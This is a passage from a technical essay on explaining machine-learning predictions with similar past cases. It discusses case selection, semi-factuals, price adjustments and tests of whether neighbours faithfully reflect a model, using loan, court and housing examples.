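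Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In Kenny and Keane's tests, a laptop calculated the attributions for all 67,557 Connect-4 cases in about 40 seconds. Weighting a new query took up to 30 seconds, and searching for similar cases took a small fraction of a second. The attributions need recalculating whenever the model changes.

Users are more likely to notice that some neighbours look nothing like the query. Suppose a model predicts slightly higher risk for both very young and very old applicants. Age might then add two points to the predicted risk for both a 22-year-old and a 75-year-old, and a search on attributions would treat them as the same age. That accurately reflects how the model treated them, but a loan officer who sees a pensioner offered as the closest match to a student may well conclude that the search is broken. Weighting the original features by their global importance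 reduces the problem, since two people then count as similar only if their actual values are close on the features that matter. Otherwise, designers need to tell users on screen that the model treated the two ages alike.

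## Choosing how many and which cases to show

A search can rank the whole case base, but a loan officer will read only a few records. The designer has to decide how many to show, how far they may be from the query, and whether the nearest ones are the best choice.

### How many cases

One case is quick to read and easy to compare with the query, but it is weak evidence about risk. If 20% of applicants like Q default, a single case will be a repaid loan four times out of five. Three cases aren't much better. All three will be repaid loans 51% of the time if the default rate is 20%, and 86% of the time if it is 5%, so a loan officer who sees three repaid loans can barely tell a 5% risk from a 20% one.

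A larger group gives a usable estimate of the default rate. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 20 cases and 4 points with 100. But 100 records are too many to read, and the added cases are less similar to the query. If the stored cases are spread evenly over three features, the farthest of 100 neighbours is about 3.2 times as far from the query as the farthest of 3.

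The tool in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* lets the user choose k. It shows the cases as dots in a scatter plot, coloured by true outcome, with more similar cases closer together. An analyst can take in 20 cases this way, although a two-dimensional plot can only approximate the distances between records with many features.

A screen can also show two or three full records and, separately, the rate from a larger group: "Of the 50 most similar past applicants, 9 defaulted. Here are the closest three." Without the rate, the choice of k can change what a reader concludes. In the loan example, the nearest case is a default, but two of the nearest three are repaid loans.

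If k-NN itself makes the prediction, leaving out any of the k neighbours hides part of the calculation. In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) give an example in which a classifier predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. Two of the three neighbours are over the limit, each with a similarity of 0.4, and the third is under it, with a similarity of 0.75. "Over" wins the vote by 0.8 to 0.75, yet the nearest case is under the limit. For close votes like this, they suggest showing cases for each competing outcome.

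### Ties and near-duplicates

Ties are common when features are categories or small whole numbers. If three applicants tie for third place, many programs will show whichever comes first in the database. It is better to show all three, or to break ties by a rule fixed in advance, such as preferring the most recent loan. The rule must not depend on the outcome, or the designer could use it to favor repaid loans. When calculating a rate, the program can count each of the three as a third of a case.

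How to treat near-duplicates depends on where they come from. Three similar loans to one borrower are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so the program should keep only one per borrower. Three different people with the same income, age and payment record are three pieces of evidence, so the rate should include all of them, even if the screen shows only one in full and the number of others that match.

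*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* studies a related problem with ranking training texts by estimated influence. The top texts are often redundant, or are outliers that rank high whatever the output. The paper scores small sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 texts by how well they can together reproduce the change that training on the explained text would make to the model. Sets chosen by common rules, such as taking the highest-ranked texts, often scored worse than sets chosen at random.

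The proposed remedy rewards a set for covering the other candidates. For each candidate, the program finds the most similar member of the set, and it adds up these similarities. Suppose three loans are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and a fourth has a similarity of only 0.3 to each of them. If the set already contains one of the three, adding a second raises the total by 0.1, while adding the fourth loan raises it by 0.7. The program then balances this gain against the original ranking by choosing the candidate with the highest value of

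(gain + 1)^λ / cost^(1 − λ)

where a higher-ranked candidate has a lower cost. Setting λ to 0 keeps the original ranking, and setting it to 1 considers only coverage. With λ at 0.5, the fourth loan beats the near-duplicate as long as its cost is less than 1.55 times as high.

The paper tests this on three small language models and has no user study. For loans, distance could serve as the cost. A varied set gives a poor idea of how common each outcome is. If 95 of the nearest 100 applicants repaid, showing one repaid loan and one default covers both outcomes but makes them look equally likely.

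### When a case is too far away

A k-NN search always finds k cases, so the designer needs a separate rule for rejecting poor matches. One way to set a cut-off is to measure the distance from each stored case to its own nearest neighbour, and use the value that 95% of these distances fall within. If the cut-off for the loans is 1.2, then B (1.06 from Q) is close enough to show, but C (1.55) and A (2.83) are not.

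A cut-off on the total distance still allows a large difference on a single feature. With a limit of 1.2, a case that otherwise matches Q perfectly can be 12 years older or have one more missed payment. If loan officers consider either difference unacceptable, the designer can add a limit for that feature. Changing the scaling or weights changes the distances, so the designer then has to recalculate the cut-off.

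If fewer than k cases are similar enough, the screen should show only those. If none are, it should show a message such as "No past applicant is similar enough to compare." The loan officer then knows that the model is making a prediction about a kind of applicant who is rare in the records, and may want to look at the application more carefully. Showing an unsuitable case would hide how rare the applicant is.

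### Cases nearer the decision boundary

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, argue that a case between the query and the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, can be more convincing than a very close neighbour. Suppose a system predicts that a man is over the drink-drive limit. Someone of the same weight who drank less and was still over the limit supports the prediction better than someone who drank slightly more.

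To find such cases, an expert draws a curve for each feature and each outcome. For the "over" prediction, the curve for alcohol gives a high score to people who drank less than the person in the query and a low score to people who drank more. The score falls gradually as the gap widens. The program adds up the scores, multiplied by any feature weights, and picks the highest-scoring case that has the predicted outcome. According to Cummins and Bridge, an expert preferred this case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was a comparison in which the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. The preference was clear, but the test involved only one expert and nine queries.

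With 20 features and two outcomes, the expert has to draw 40 curves. To avoid this work, Cummins and Bridge tried three rules that use only the ordinary distance. Each rule starts from the nearest unlike neighbour, which must also lie on the far side of the boundary so that a stray case near the query doesn't mislead the search. They tested the rules on data from 127 people who had been drinking in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005, with five equally weighted features and a breathalyser reading for each person.

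| Rule | Which case it picks among those with the predicted outcome | How often it found none | Comparisons won, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's curves | The one with the highest score | 5% | 14 |
| Sim-Miss | The one most similar to the unlike neighbour | 20% | 61 |
| Global-Sim | The same, but it must be nearer to the query than the unlike neighbour is | 41% | 36 |
| Attr-Sim | The one that is nearer to the query than the unlike neighbour is on the most features | 24% | 57 |

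When a rule found no suitable case, the program used the nearest case with the predicted outcome. For the last column, 30 staff and students from the researchers' department each saw six pairs of cases and chose the more convincing case in each. Sim-Miss beat the expert's curves by 27 votes to 2. This surprised Cummins and Bridge, who acknowledge that the curves they used may have been wrong for this subject.

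The comparisons left out every fallback case, so they don't show whether the rules that need little computation beat the nearest neighbour. They also included only queries with correct predictions. This matters because all these rules pick a case that agrees with the prediction, so they will search for the most persuasive case in its favour even when it is wrong.

The loan example also shows a weakness in that an applicant close to an unlike case isn't necessarily riskier. Suppose the model predicts that Q will repay. The nearest unlike neighbour is B, who defaulted. Of the two applicants who repaid, C is closer to B (a distance of 1.64) than A is (2.08), so Sim-Miss picks C. But C has a higher income than Q and no missed payments, so C's repayment is hardly a stronger argument that Q will repay. A's repayment is a better argument, because A missed two payments and still repaid.

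A isn't ideal either, because A is twenty years older than Q, and older applicants may be safer. Cummins and Bridge suggest a display could separate the features that support the prediction from those that oppose it. They also warn that cases near the boundary are more likely to contain errors. A defaulter wrongly recorded as having repaid would look like a very persuasive example of a risky applicant who repaid. Choosing a less extreme case between the query and the boundary would reduce this risk.

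### "Even if" explanations

Researchers now often call such cases semi-factuals, because they support statements such as "even if you had missed two payments, you would have been accepted". In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) tested eight methods of finding semi-factuals on seven datasets. Four of the methods used an unlike case as a guide. They concluded that this guidance isn't needed to find the best semi-factuals.

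One of the unguided methods, Most Distant Neighbor, looks for a stored case with the same outcome that matches the query on most features but differs greatly on one. Its original score is the share of matching features plus the size of the large difference, as a fraction of the largest difference available. An applicant who matches Q on income and age but has three missed payments, when the most any stored applicant has is four, scores 2/3 + 3/4 = 1.42. One who matches only on income and has four missed payments scores 1/3 + 1 = 1.33. The version in the 2024 tests divides the score by the number of features that differ, which favours cases that a person can describe in one sentence. The first applicant stays at 1.42 and the second drops to 0.67.

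A semi-factual can leave the user wondering why such a large difference didn't matter. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, propose adding the reason. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and has been approved for a $20,000 loan. Mark learns that his credit score would have allowed him to borrow $65,000. To find the reason, the program raises the loan amount in steps and checks which other feature contributes more and more to the approval. In user studies, people preferred these fuller explanations.

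The 2026 method generates its cases, so $65,000 is what the model would approve, not a loan that anyone repaid. A system that shows real cases could still use the idea by naming the feature that seems to have made up for the difference.

### The nearest unlike neighbour

A nearest unlike neighbour, by contrast, gives the user a reason to doubt the prediction. For a prediction that Q will repay, this neighbour is B, who is also the nearest case overall. A loan officer who sees only C would not learn that a closer match had defaulted.

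The designer has to decide whether "unlike" refers to the recorded outcome or to the model's prediction. If the model also predicted that B would repay, B is a similar applicant for whom the model was wrong. If it predicted a default, comparing Q with B gives some idea of what changes the prediction. The label on the screen should make clear which of these B shows.

Showing both the nearest repaid loan and the nearest default is fairer than showing only cases whose outcomes match the model's prediction. The screen should include both distances, here 1.55 and 1.06, because it is a warning sign if the closest case had a different outcome from the one predicted. It should also include the default rate in a larger group of loans, because showing one case of each kind suggests that the two outcomes are equally likely.

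### Choosing typical cases

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried showing more typical examples instead of closer ones. They used a neural network that recognises handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India that their participants were unlikely to know. The method has six steps:

1. LIME finds the patches of each training image that matter most to the network's prediction.
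2. For each digit, the program takes 1,000 images and keeps the patches that recur.
3. SAGE, a measure of a feature's importance across a whole dataset, identifies patches that contribute little, and the program drops them.
4. The program groups patches of similar shape and keeps the best from each group, up to seven per digit.
5. It makes a typical image of each digit from the median value of every pixel.
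6. It ranks the training images of the predicted digit by how closely they match the typical image within the chosen patches, and shows the best three.

The chosen images were farther from the query than those found by a k-NN search based on the network (an average of 6.87 versus 4.92), but closer to the typical image (4.14 versus 5.55).

In the user study, 98 people judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong. Each person saw either the typical examples or the k-NN ones.

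| | Typical examples | k-NN examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rated correctness of right predictions (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Share of predictions judged accurately | 70% | 65% |
| Share of predictions misjudged | 17% | 21% |
| Time per image | 12.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |

People who saw typical examples were better at spotting errors and no more suspicious of correct predictions, but they didn't find the explanations more helpful or trust the system more. They probably spotted errors better because k-NN tends to match an odd-looking digit with other odd-looking digits, which makes a wrong prediction seem plausible, while a typical example makes the mismatch obvious.

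The ranking formula in step 6 compares each training image with the typical image and doesn't include the query. If it were applied as written to all the images of a digit, it would return the same three examples for every query predicted to be that digit, so the examples are closer to prototypes than to similar cases.

The result may not carry over to loans. A person can spot a misclassified digit by comparing its shape with an example, but nobody can tell from an application whether the applicant will repay. Someone shown three typical repaid loans might notice that Q is an unusual applicant, but wouldn't learn whether unusual applicants like Q repaid. The study also used only clean images from a single dataset. Its k-NN search took its weights from the network, so it didn't test equal weighting.

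### Showing how the cases differ

Whichever cases the designer chooses, users need to see how they differ from the query. One useful figure is each feature's share of the squared distance, which the program gets by dividing the feature's weighted squared difference by the total. With equal weights, the standardised loans give:

| Loan | Income | Age | Missed payments | Distance from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
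| B (defaulted) | 8% | 4% | 88% | 1.06 |
| C (repaid) | 7% | 93% | 0% | 1.55 |
| A (repaid) | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.83 |

The shares show why a case isn't closer, but they don't show the direction or size of each difference. The 88% for B would be the same if B had one fewer missed payment than the query instead of one more. A feature can also account for 88% of a tiny distance. So the screen should show the actual differences first: "B earned 6,000 more, was two years older and had missed one more payment." The shares can then determine which difference to highlight.

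They also can't show which features separate the query from cases with the other outcome. To measure this, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, score each feature separately. They take the query's average distance on that feature from its nearest neighbours with the other outcome, then subtract its average distance from its nearest neighbours with the predicted outcome. If Q is predicted to repay and one neighbour of each kind is used, the scores are −0.1 for income, −1.3 for age and +1.0 for missed payments. Q is closer to the repaid loan only on missed payments, and is much closer in age to the defaulter. Vascotto and colleagues found that these scores were, on average, less stable under small changes to the query than the explanations they used for a random forest and a neural network.

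In *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, Doyle thinks a case alone is often not enough, and adds generated text explaining why the case is suitable and where it may not be. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Walsh and Cunningham, 2006) describes a system that takes this approach for treating bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children. The system shows a past patient, text on the relevant features and an estimate of its confidence.

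Cases with many features are harder to present. Cummins and Bridge noticed that an expert had difficulty judging cases with 14 features. Leaving out the less important features makes a case easier to read, but they point out that users may then suspect the system of hiding something. The screen could first show where the past case differs most from the new one, and let users open the full record.

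### Adjusting the cases to match the query

Property appraisers list the differences and also estimate what each one is worth. Suppose a comparable house sold for $500,000, and the house to be priced has 500 more square feet but is three miles farther from the city centre. If 1,000 square feet add $20,000 and each mile takes off $5,000, the adjustments are +$10,000 and −$15,000, so the adjusted price is $495,000. This example comes from *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which mistakenly gives the result as $505,000.

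Fixed amounts like these assume that every extra square foot is worth the same, whatever the size of the house. Zhang and colleagues instead take the adjustments from the model that made the prediction:

1. Start with one or more similar cases whose actual prices are known.
2. Change each case into the query in a series of small steps, ideally one feature at a time.
3. Estimate from the model's predictions how much each step changes the price, and add the changes to the actual price.
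4. Average the adjusted prices, giving more weight to the more similar cases.

The method does not specify how to choose the cases in step 1. Zhang and colleagues measure how close the cases are using Manhattan distance on standardised features, all weighted equally.

In step 2, the program fits a path of straight segments by minimising the sum of five penalties. One penalises departures from the model's predictions. The other four, on the path's shape, penalise changing many features at once, changing the same feature repeatedly, reversing direction, and taking very uneven steps. Strengthening these four makes the path easier to read but less accurate.

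One of their screens shows a house that sold for $600,000:

| Step | Change | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $600,000 |
| 1 | Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| 2 | Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| 3 | Distance to the centre from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second house sold for $710,000, and its adjusted price is $662,300. With weights of 46% and 54%, the final estimate is $620,200. (The amounts are rounded.)

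Showing the steps lets a user question them. For example, step 3 adds $44,800 for being about 80 metres closer to the centre, which hardly any buyer would pay. The screen is less helpful for judging how similar the two houses are to the query. It presents the 46% and 54% as similarity scores, but these scores always add up to 100%, so a single comparable would score 100% however poor a match it was.

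### How well the adjustments worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. For house prices, the model's average error was $107,800. They compared stepwise adjustments with three alternatives: a weighted average of the unadjusted cases, a linear regression fitted to those cases, and linear adjustments from a LIME model around each case. Stepwise adjustments produced prices that were closest to the true prices, to the model's predictions and to each other. Linear adjustments came second, and the regression did about as badly as no adjustment.

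They then recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person used one of the four methods, with one to four comparables at a time, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Everyone could also see the model's prediction. People with stepwise adjustments made smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). Linear adjustments were no better than unadjusted cases.

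Errors fell when people had two comparables instead of one, stayed low with three, and rose again with four. Ranges narrowed when people had two comparables instead of one, but didn't narrow further with more. This supports showing two or three full records, at least when each comes with a column of adjustments.

An earlier study with 25 students helps explain these results. Some students with unadjusted cases relied on only the closest one or two. Others noticed that the model had priced all the comparables too low, and raised their own estimates to correct for it. Students liked seeing one change at a time, but several found the full table overwhelming and usually kept the steps hidden.

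Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who had six years of valuation experience on average. They liked the format because it resembles their own work. One warned that the houses in the intermediate steps don't exist and have no market price, so relying on them could add uncertainty. Another saw a very large adjustment as a sign that the comparable wasn't similar enough.

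### Does adjustment make up for a crude distance?

Adjustment should make a poor choice of cases less harmful. If an equally weighted search returns a house that is much too large, the buyer no longer has to guess what the extra space is worth. In the energy data, stepwise estimates stayed about as accurate when the comparables were farther away, but for house prices, errors still grew with distance. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare different feature weights, so there is no direct evidence of how much their method reduces the harm from equal weighting.

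Some of the improvement also comes at a price. If the steps follow the model exactly, everything between the start and the end cancels out:

adjusted price = actual price of the comparable + (prediction for the query − prediction for the comparable)

This equals the model's prediction for the query plus the amount by which the model underpriced the comparable, so each adjusted case repeats the model's prediction, corrected for one nearby error. The correction is useful, and some of the students were making it in their heads. But the cases no longer provide evidence independent of the model, and getting such evidence was perhaps the best reason for weighting features equally. For example, if a lender's model ignores missed payments, the adjustment for them will be zero.

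The formula also explains why adjusted prices lie close together, since they differ only as much as the model's errors on the comparables do. One student said the small differences gave him more confidence, but five adjusted prices within $10,000 of each other may only mean that the model makes about the same error on all five houses.

The fitted path may not follow the model closely. In the example above, the model's predictions for the $600,000 house and the query differ by $49,800, but the three steps lower the price by only $29,300. For the second house, the figures are $125,400 and $47,700. A designer can compare the two figures for every case, and should warn the user or leave out the adjustments when they differ widely.

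Adjustment also suits prices better than yes/no outcomes. Suppose the model adds 12 percentage points of risk for a missed payment. The program can subtract 12 points from B's predicted risk, but not from B's actual outcome, which was a default. Zhang and colleagues suggest working with probabilities in such cases. The adjusted figure is then a prediction, and the screen should show it separately from the actual outcome.

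The adjustments can still improve the choice of cases. In the example, they add up to a net change of only 5% of the sale price because a large decrease and a large increase partly cancel out. Ignoring the signs, they total $124,400, or 21%. A program could retrieve 20 houses with an equally weighted search, add up the sizes of the adjustments for each, and show the buyer the three houses with the smallest totals, along with their unadjusted sale prices. The model would then help to reject poor matches.

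## Checking whether the cases reflect the model's reasoning

In most systems that show similar past cases beside a prediction, the model didn't use those cases to make it, though a loan officer who sees three past loans may well assume that it did. In *Position*, Dodge (2022) argues that designers shouldn't explain predictions with similar cases unless the model is a nearest-neighbour method or something close to one. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. It doesn't look up cases in the case base, so a list of neighbours describes a procedure that the model did not follow.

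Dodge calls this a lack of soundness, a term from Todd Kulesza and colleagues. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. Few models meet his condition. In a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, k-NN didn't have its own category, and "other" methods made up only 3.3%.

He also objects that neighbours show where the query lies among the stored cases but not where the model's decision boundary is. A two-year gap in age may change the prediction for an applicant near the boundary but not for one far from it, although the distance is the same. Features missing from the records are another problem, because adding them could change which case is nearest. A model trained on the same records lacks those features too, so their absence makes the cases weaker evidence about the applicant but no less faithful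 to the model.

### When the neighbours contradict the prediction

Dodge's most striking examples are what he calls self-refuting explanations, in which the model predicts one outcome but most of the similar cases had the other. He reports this fault in 16% of the test cases in an earlier study.

That study, *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), used a logistic regression to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The model was correct about 67% of the time and used five features: race, age band, number of earlier convictions (also in bands), whether the charge was a felony, and whether the defendant had juvenile convictions. These features allow only 200 combinations, and there were 4,222 training cases, so the search often found people who matched the defendant exactly. The explanation then gave the share of those people who had the predicted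 outcome. In one explanation, 10 people in the training data were identical to the defendant, Iliana, and six of them had reoffended. In the 16% mentioned earlier, fewer than half of the matching people had the predicted outcome.

Better feature weights would not have prevented this. An exact match has a distance of zero under any set of weights, so it always comes first. A logistic regression also gives people with identical features the same prediction, so in each of these cases the model was wrong about most of the matching people in its training data.

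Some of those conflicts may be due to chance. If 60% of a certain type of defendant reoffend and the records contain five of them, there is a 32% chance that fewer than half of the five reoffended. With 25 defendants, the chance is still 15%. So when the similar cases conflict with the prediction, that is a reason to look at the prediction again, and the screen should show how many cases the explanation uses.

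*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) requires, at a minimum, that such conflicts not occur. In its "identical class test", the most similar training case must belong to the class that the model predicts. Otherwise the explanation amounts to saying that an image shows a cat because a similar image shows a dog, and users may reject a correct prediction. Some similarity measures fail this test.

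The test works better for pictures of animals than for loans. Two nearly identical pictures almost always show the same animal, but two nearly identical borrowers can have different outcomes by chance, so even a correct prediction can fail the test. A designer could pass the test every time by searching only among loans with the predicted outcome, but the loan officer would then never see similar loans whose outcomes contradict the prediction.

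### Using neighbours to question a prediction in court

The usual reply to Dodge is that similar cases can help justify a prediction, or cast doubt on it, without describing how the model reached it. Lau and Biedermann develop this idea for courts in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*. They point out that a judge can't tell from a tool's overall accuracy how good one particular output is. Similarly, an appeal court would not review a ruling by looking up how often higher courts reverse that judge. Lawyers already argue from the closest precedents, and in the United States they must disclose those that count against their client.

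One proposal is to find the nearest case in the tool's training data, then check whether it is really similar and whether its outcome matches the tool's output. The examples include a score for the risk of reoffending and software that sorts documents before a trial. In the second example, the software wrongly marks a document as irrelevant, so the other side never receives it.

| Nearest past case | Risk score | Missing document |
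|---|---|---|
| Similar, with the same outcome or label | The case raises no doubt about the score | The people who trained the software may have done it badly |
| Similar, with a different outcome or label | The defendant is a borderline case, so look further | The document is a borderline case, and some errors are inevitable |
| Not similar | There may be reason to disregard the score | The document is unusual, or the training documents were not representative |

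Neighbours have to be interpreted differently in fingerprint comparison, because each stored print belongs to one finger and the neighbours are rival candidates. If the second-nearest print seems to match the mark from the crime scene as well as the nearest does, the examiner should hesitate. Lau and Biedermann also suggest looking up the neighbours of the chosen print. If several of them resemble the mark just as closely, the match is less convincing.

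For risk scores, a single neighbour is as weak a guide as a single past loan. Two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of what one other person did. Lau and Biedermann allow for using more neighbours, which helps. They also want the search to use the tool's own measure of distance, but the company behind COMPAS, a widely used risk tool, keeps the tool's workings secret. A court could run an equally weighted search instead, but it would then have to consider whether a conflict came from the tool or from the search.

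Their article sets out a proposal and doesn't test it. A designer can do so by checking whether the model is wrong more often when the neighbours disagree with it. Suppose the model is right about 90% of held-back loans, and the majority of the neighbours is right about 80%. The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Neighbours share all the model's mistakes |
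|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy when the neighbours agree | 97% | 89% |
| Model's accuracy when they disagree | 69% | 100% |

In the first column, disagreement between the model and the neighbours is a useful warning. In the second, agreement means almost nothing, and a loan officer who overruled the model whenever the neighbours disagreed would be wrong every time. Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between, because an equally weighted search doesn't use the model's weights but usually relies on the same records. If those records contain only accepted applicants, both the model and the search will make risky applicants look too safe.

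Making the comparison separately for high-confidence and low-confidence predictions is also useful, because the model's own score may already identify the loans on which the neighbours disagree.

### Measuring agreement, overlap and stability

If the screen does claim that the cases reflect the model, the designer needs to test that claim on held-back cases. The agreement score comes first because it is cheap to calculate:

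A = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ m(qᵢ) = f(qᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of test cases, f(qᵢ) is the model's prediction for test case i, and m(qᵢ) is the most common recorded outcome among its k neighbours. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A high score can partly reflect chance agreement. Suppose the model predicts repayment for 90% of applicants, and the neighbours also point to repayment for 90%. Even if the two were unrelated, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Kenny and Keane found an average score of 0.91 for equal weights, which in this example would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

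Next comes the share of self-refuting cases:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ sᵢ < ½ ]

where sᵢ is the share of the k neighbours whose recorded outcome matches the model's prediction. If the model predicts that Q will repay, s is 2/3 with three neighbours, since A and C repaid and B defaulted. With one neighbour it is 0, because that neighbour is B.

With two outcomes and an odd k, S is 1 − A. It is more useful to find out why those cases conflict, by replacing each neighbour's recorded outcome with the model's prediction for that neighbour. If the conflict disappears, the model predicts the same outcome for the neighbours as for the query and has been wrong about them, as with the defendants in Florida. If the conflict remains, the model predicts different outcomes for the query and its neighbours, either because the query is close to the boundary or because the search is missing a difference that affects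 the model's predictions.

The third check compares the neighbours under equal weights with those under weights taken from the model. The Jaccard index divides the number of cases that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one:

J = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|

Suppose equal weights return loans 11, 14, 23, 37 and 52 from a large case base, and the model's weights return 14, 23, 37, 60 and 81. Three loans are in both sets and seven are in at least one, so J is 3/7, or 0.43. Two random sets of five from 1,000 loans would rarely share even one loan.

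The index ignores order, and it depends on k. In the small loan example, equal weights put B first, and the sensitivity weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 1.8 put C first. The overlap is therefore 0 when k is 1, but it is 1 when k is 2 because both searches then return B and C. For this reason, the index should be calculated with k set to the number of cases users will see.

Low overlap can be harmless. In a large case base, two searches can return different people with similar incomes, ages and payment records, and the loan officer would learn much the same from either. The designer should compare the default rates and typical feature values of the two sets before concluding that the weights matter. High overlap shows that equal weighting is faithful to the model, but only if the model-derived weights themselves describe the model well.

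Finally, the designer can make small changes to the search and measure how much of the original set survives. If N is the original set and N₁ to N_R are the sets after R different changes, the stability score is the average overlap:

T = (1/R) Σᵣ J(N, Nᵣ)

In the loan example, suppose each weight can fall to 0.8 or rise to 1.25. B's squared distance from Q is 1.13 and can't rise above 1.41. C's is 2.41 and can't fall below 1.93, so B stays nearest under every combination of these weights. If the standard deviation of age in the case base rose from 10 to 15, B would be only slightly nearer than C, at a distance of 1.05 compared with 1.08. If the designer removed age, C would become nearest.

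Reporting T separately for each kind of change is best, since an average would hide this difference. A stable search can still be unfaithful. For example, a search that returned the same three loans for every applicant would score a perfect 1.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining the model

A more demanding test is to remove the neighbours from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the prediction changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) did this in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* with two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

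They first looked for the layer of the network that was best for measuring distance. For each of 1,000 test images, they used the values in each layer to find the nearest training image, then checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, agreement was 0.328 in the first layer, 0.756 after the main blocks of the network, and 0.881 in the last layer. On MNIST, it was 0.962 in the first layer and rose to 0.998.

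The early layers are still fairly close to the raw pixels, so these figures give a rough idea of how much a search on the original inputs can miss. It misses little for digits but most of what the network has learned for photographs. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* reports a similar result for accuracy on CIFAR-10, where k-NN was right 34% of the time using raw pixels and 65% using features from a trained network.

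Yadav and Chaudhuri then took 500 test images, removed the nearest training images to each one according to the last layer, and retrained the network from scratch. They also tried removing the images that influence functions ranked as most influential. The table shows how often the prediction changed:

| Which images were removed | 1 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 15 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
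| MNIST, nearest | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, most influential | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, most influential | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

Removing more images didn't change more predictions, and which method had chosen the images made little difference. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to replace the removed ones. They also warn that their test of influence functions was limited. To save computing time, they used only 100 test images, looked for influential images in a sample of 1,000, and retrained only the last layer.

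The CIFAR-10 results probably reflect the effects of retraining more than the influence of neighbours. It is hard to believe that one photograph out of 50,000 decides a fifth of all predictions. Networks often come out slightly different each time someone trains them, and the paper reports no comparison with networks retrained on the full data. The network's error measure also fell, on average, after the nearest images were removed, but it should have risen if those images had been supporting the prediction.

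On MNIST, the nearest image had the predicted label 99.8% of the time, but removing it and 19 others almost never changed the prediction. A case can therefore be a very close match by the model's own measure of similarity without noticeably affecting the prediction. Showing that the model treats an applicant like certain other people doesn't show that it made its prediction because of them.

Removal tests can also understate the effect of a group of cases. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that removing one of two duplicate training cases may change nothing, while removing both changes a lot. They divide the training data into subsets, train the model on every combination of them, and average how much adding each subset changes the prediction. SHAP applies the same rule to features.

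Suppose a lender has two branches with nearly identical customers, and a model trained on either branch, or on both, predicts a 12% risk for Q. Removing either branch's data leaves the prediction unchanged, so a removal test gives both branches an influence of zero. Brandsæter and Glad's averaging method, which counts the prediction as zero when there is no data, gives each branch 6 percentage points. It requires retraining the model many times, so it is practical only for a few large subsets. Brandsæter and Glad also show that models with similar predictions can depend on very different parts of the training data. A list of similar cases would not show this.

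### Models that predict from their neighbours

Another way to answer Dodge is to build a model for which the explanation is true. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, replace the last step of an ordinary neural network. The network gives every case a position, and the model predicts from a weighted average of the training outcomes:

P(outcome c) = Σᵢ wᵢ 1[yᵢ = c] / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−d(q, xᵢ)²)

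Here yᵢ is the outcome of training case i, and d is the distance between the positions. If the network left the three loans where standardisation puts them, B would have 78% of the total weight, C 22% and A less than 0.1%. The model would predict a 78% chance of default, calculated from these three loans alone.

NN-kNN, the network in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, also learns feature weights. Each stored case has its own range and contributes almost nothing to queries outside it. In the original 2024 version, the cases either all shared one set of feature weights or each had its own. The 2025 extension learns a few shared sets and mixes them in different proportions for each case. With a single shared set, training starts from equal weights. On an artificial dataset where one feature matters in one region and another matters elsewhere, accuracy rose from 76%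 with one set to 92% with four.

A newer method applies the idea to tabular foundation models, which researchers train in advance on many artificial tables so that they can make predictions from a new table without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, add a weighted average as the last step and call the result KernelICL. Predicting from cases costs these models little accuracy:

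| Method | Data | Ordinary network | Predicting from cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep weighted averaging | Lending Club loans | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Deep weighted averaging | Adult Income | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| Deep weighted averaging | Forest cover types | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| NN-kNN (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| NN-kNN (2025) | House numbers in photographs | 87.5% | 86.7% |
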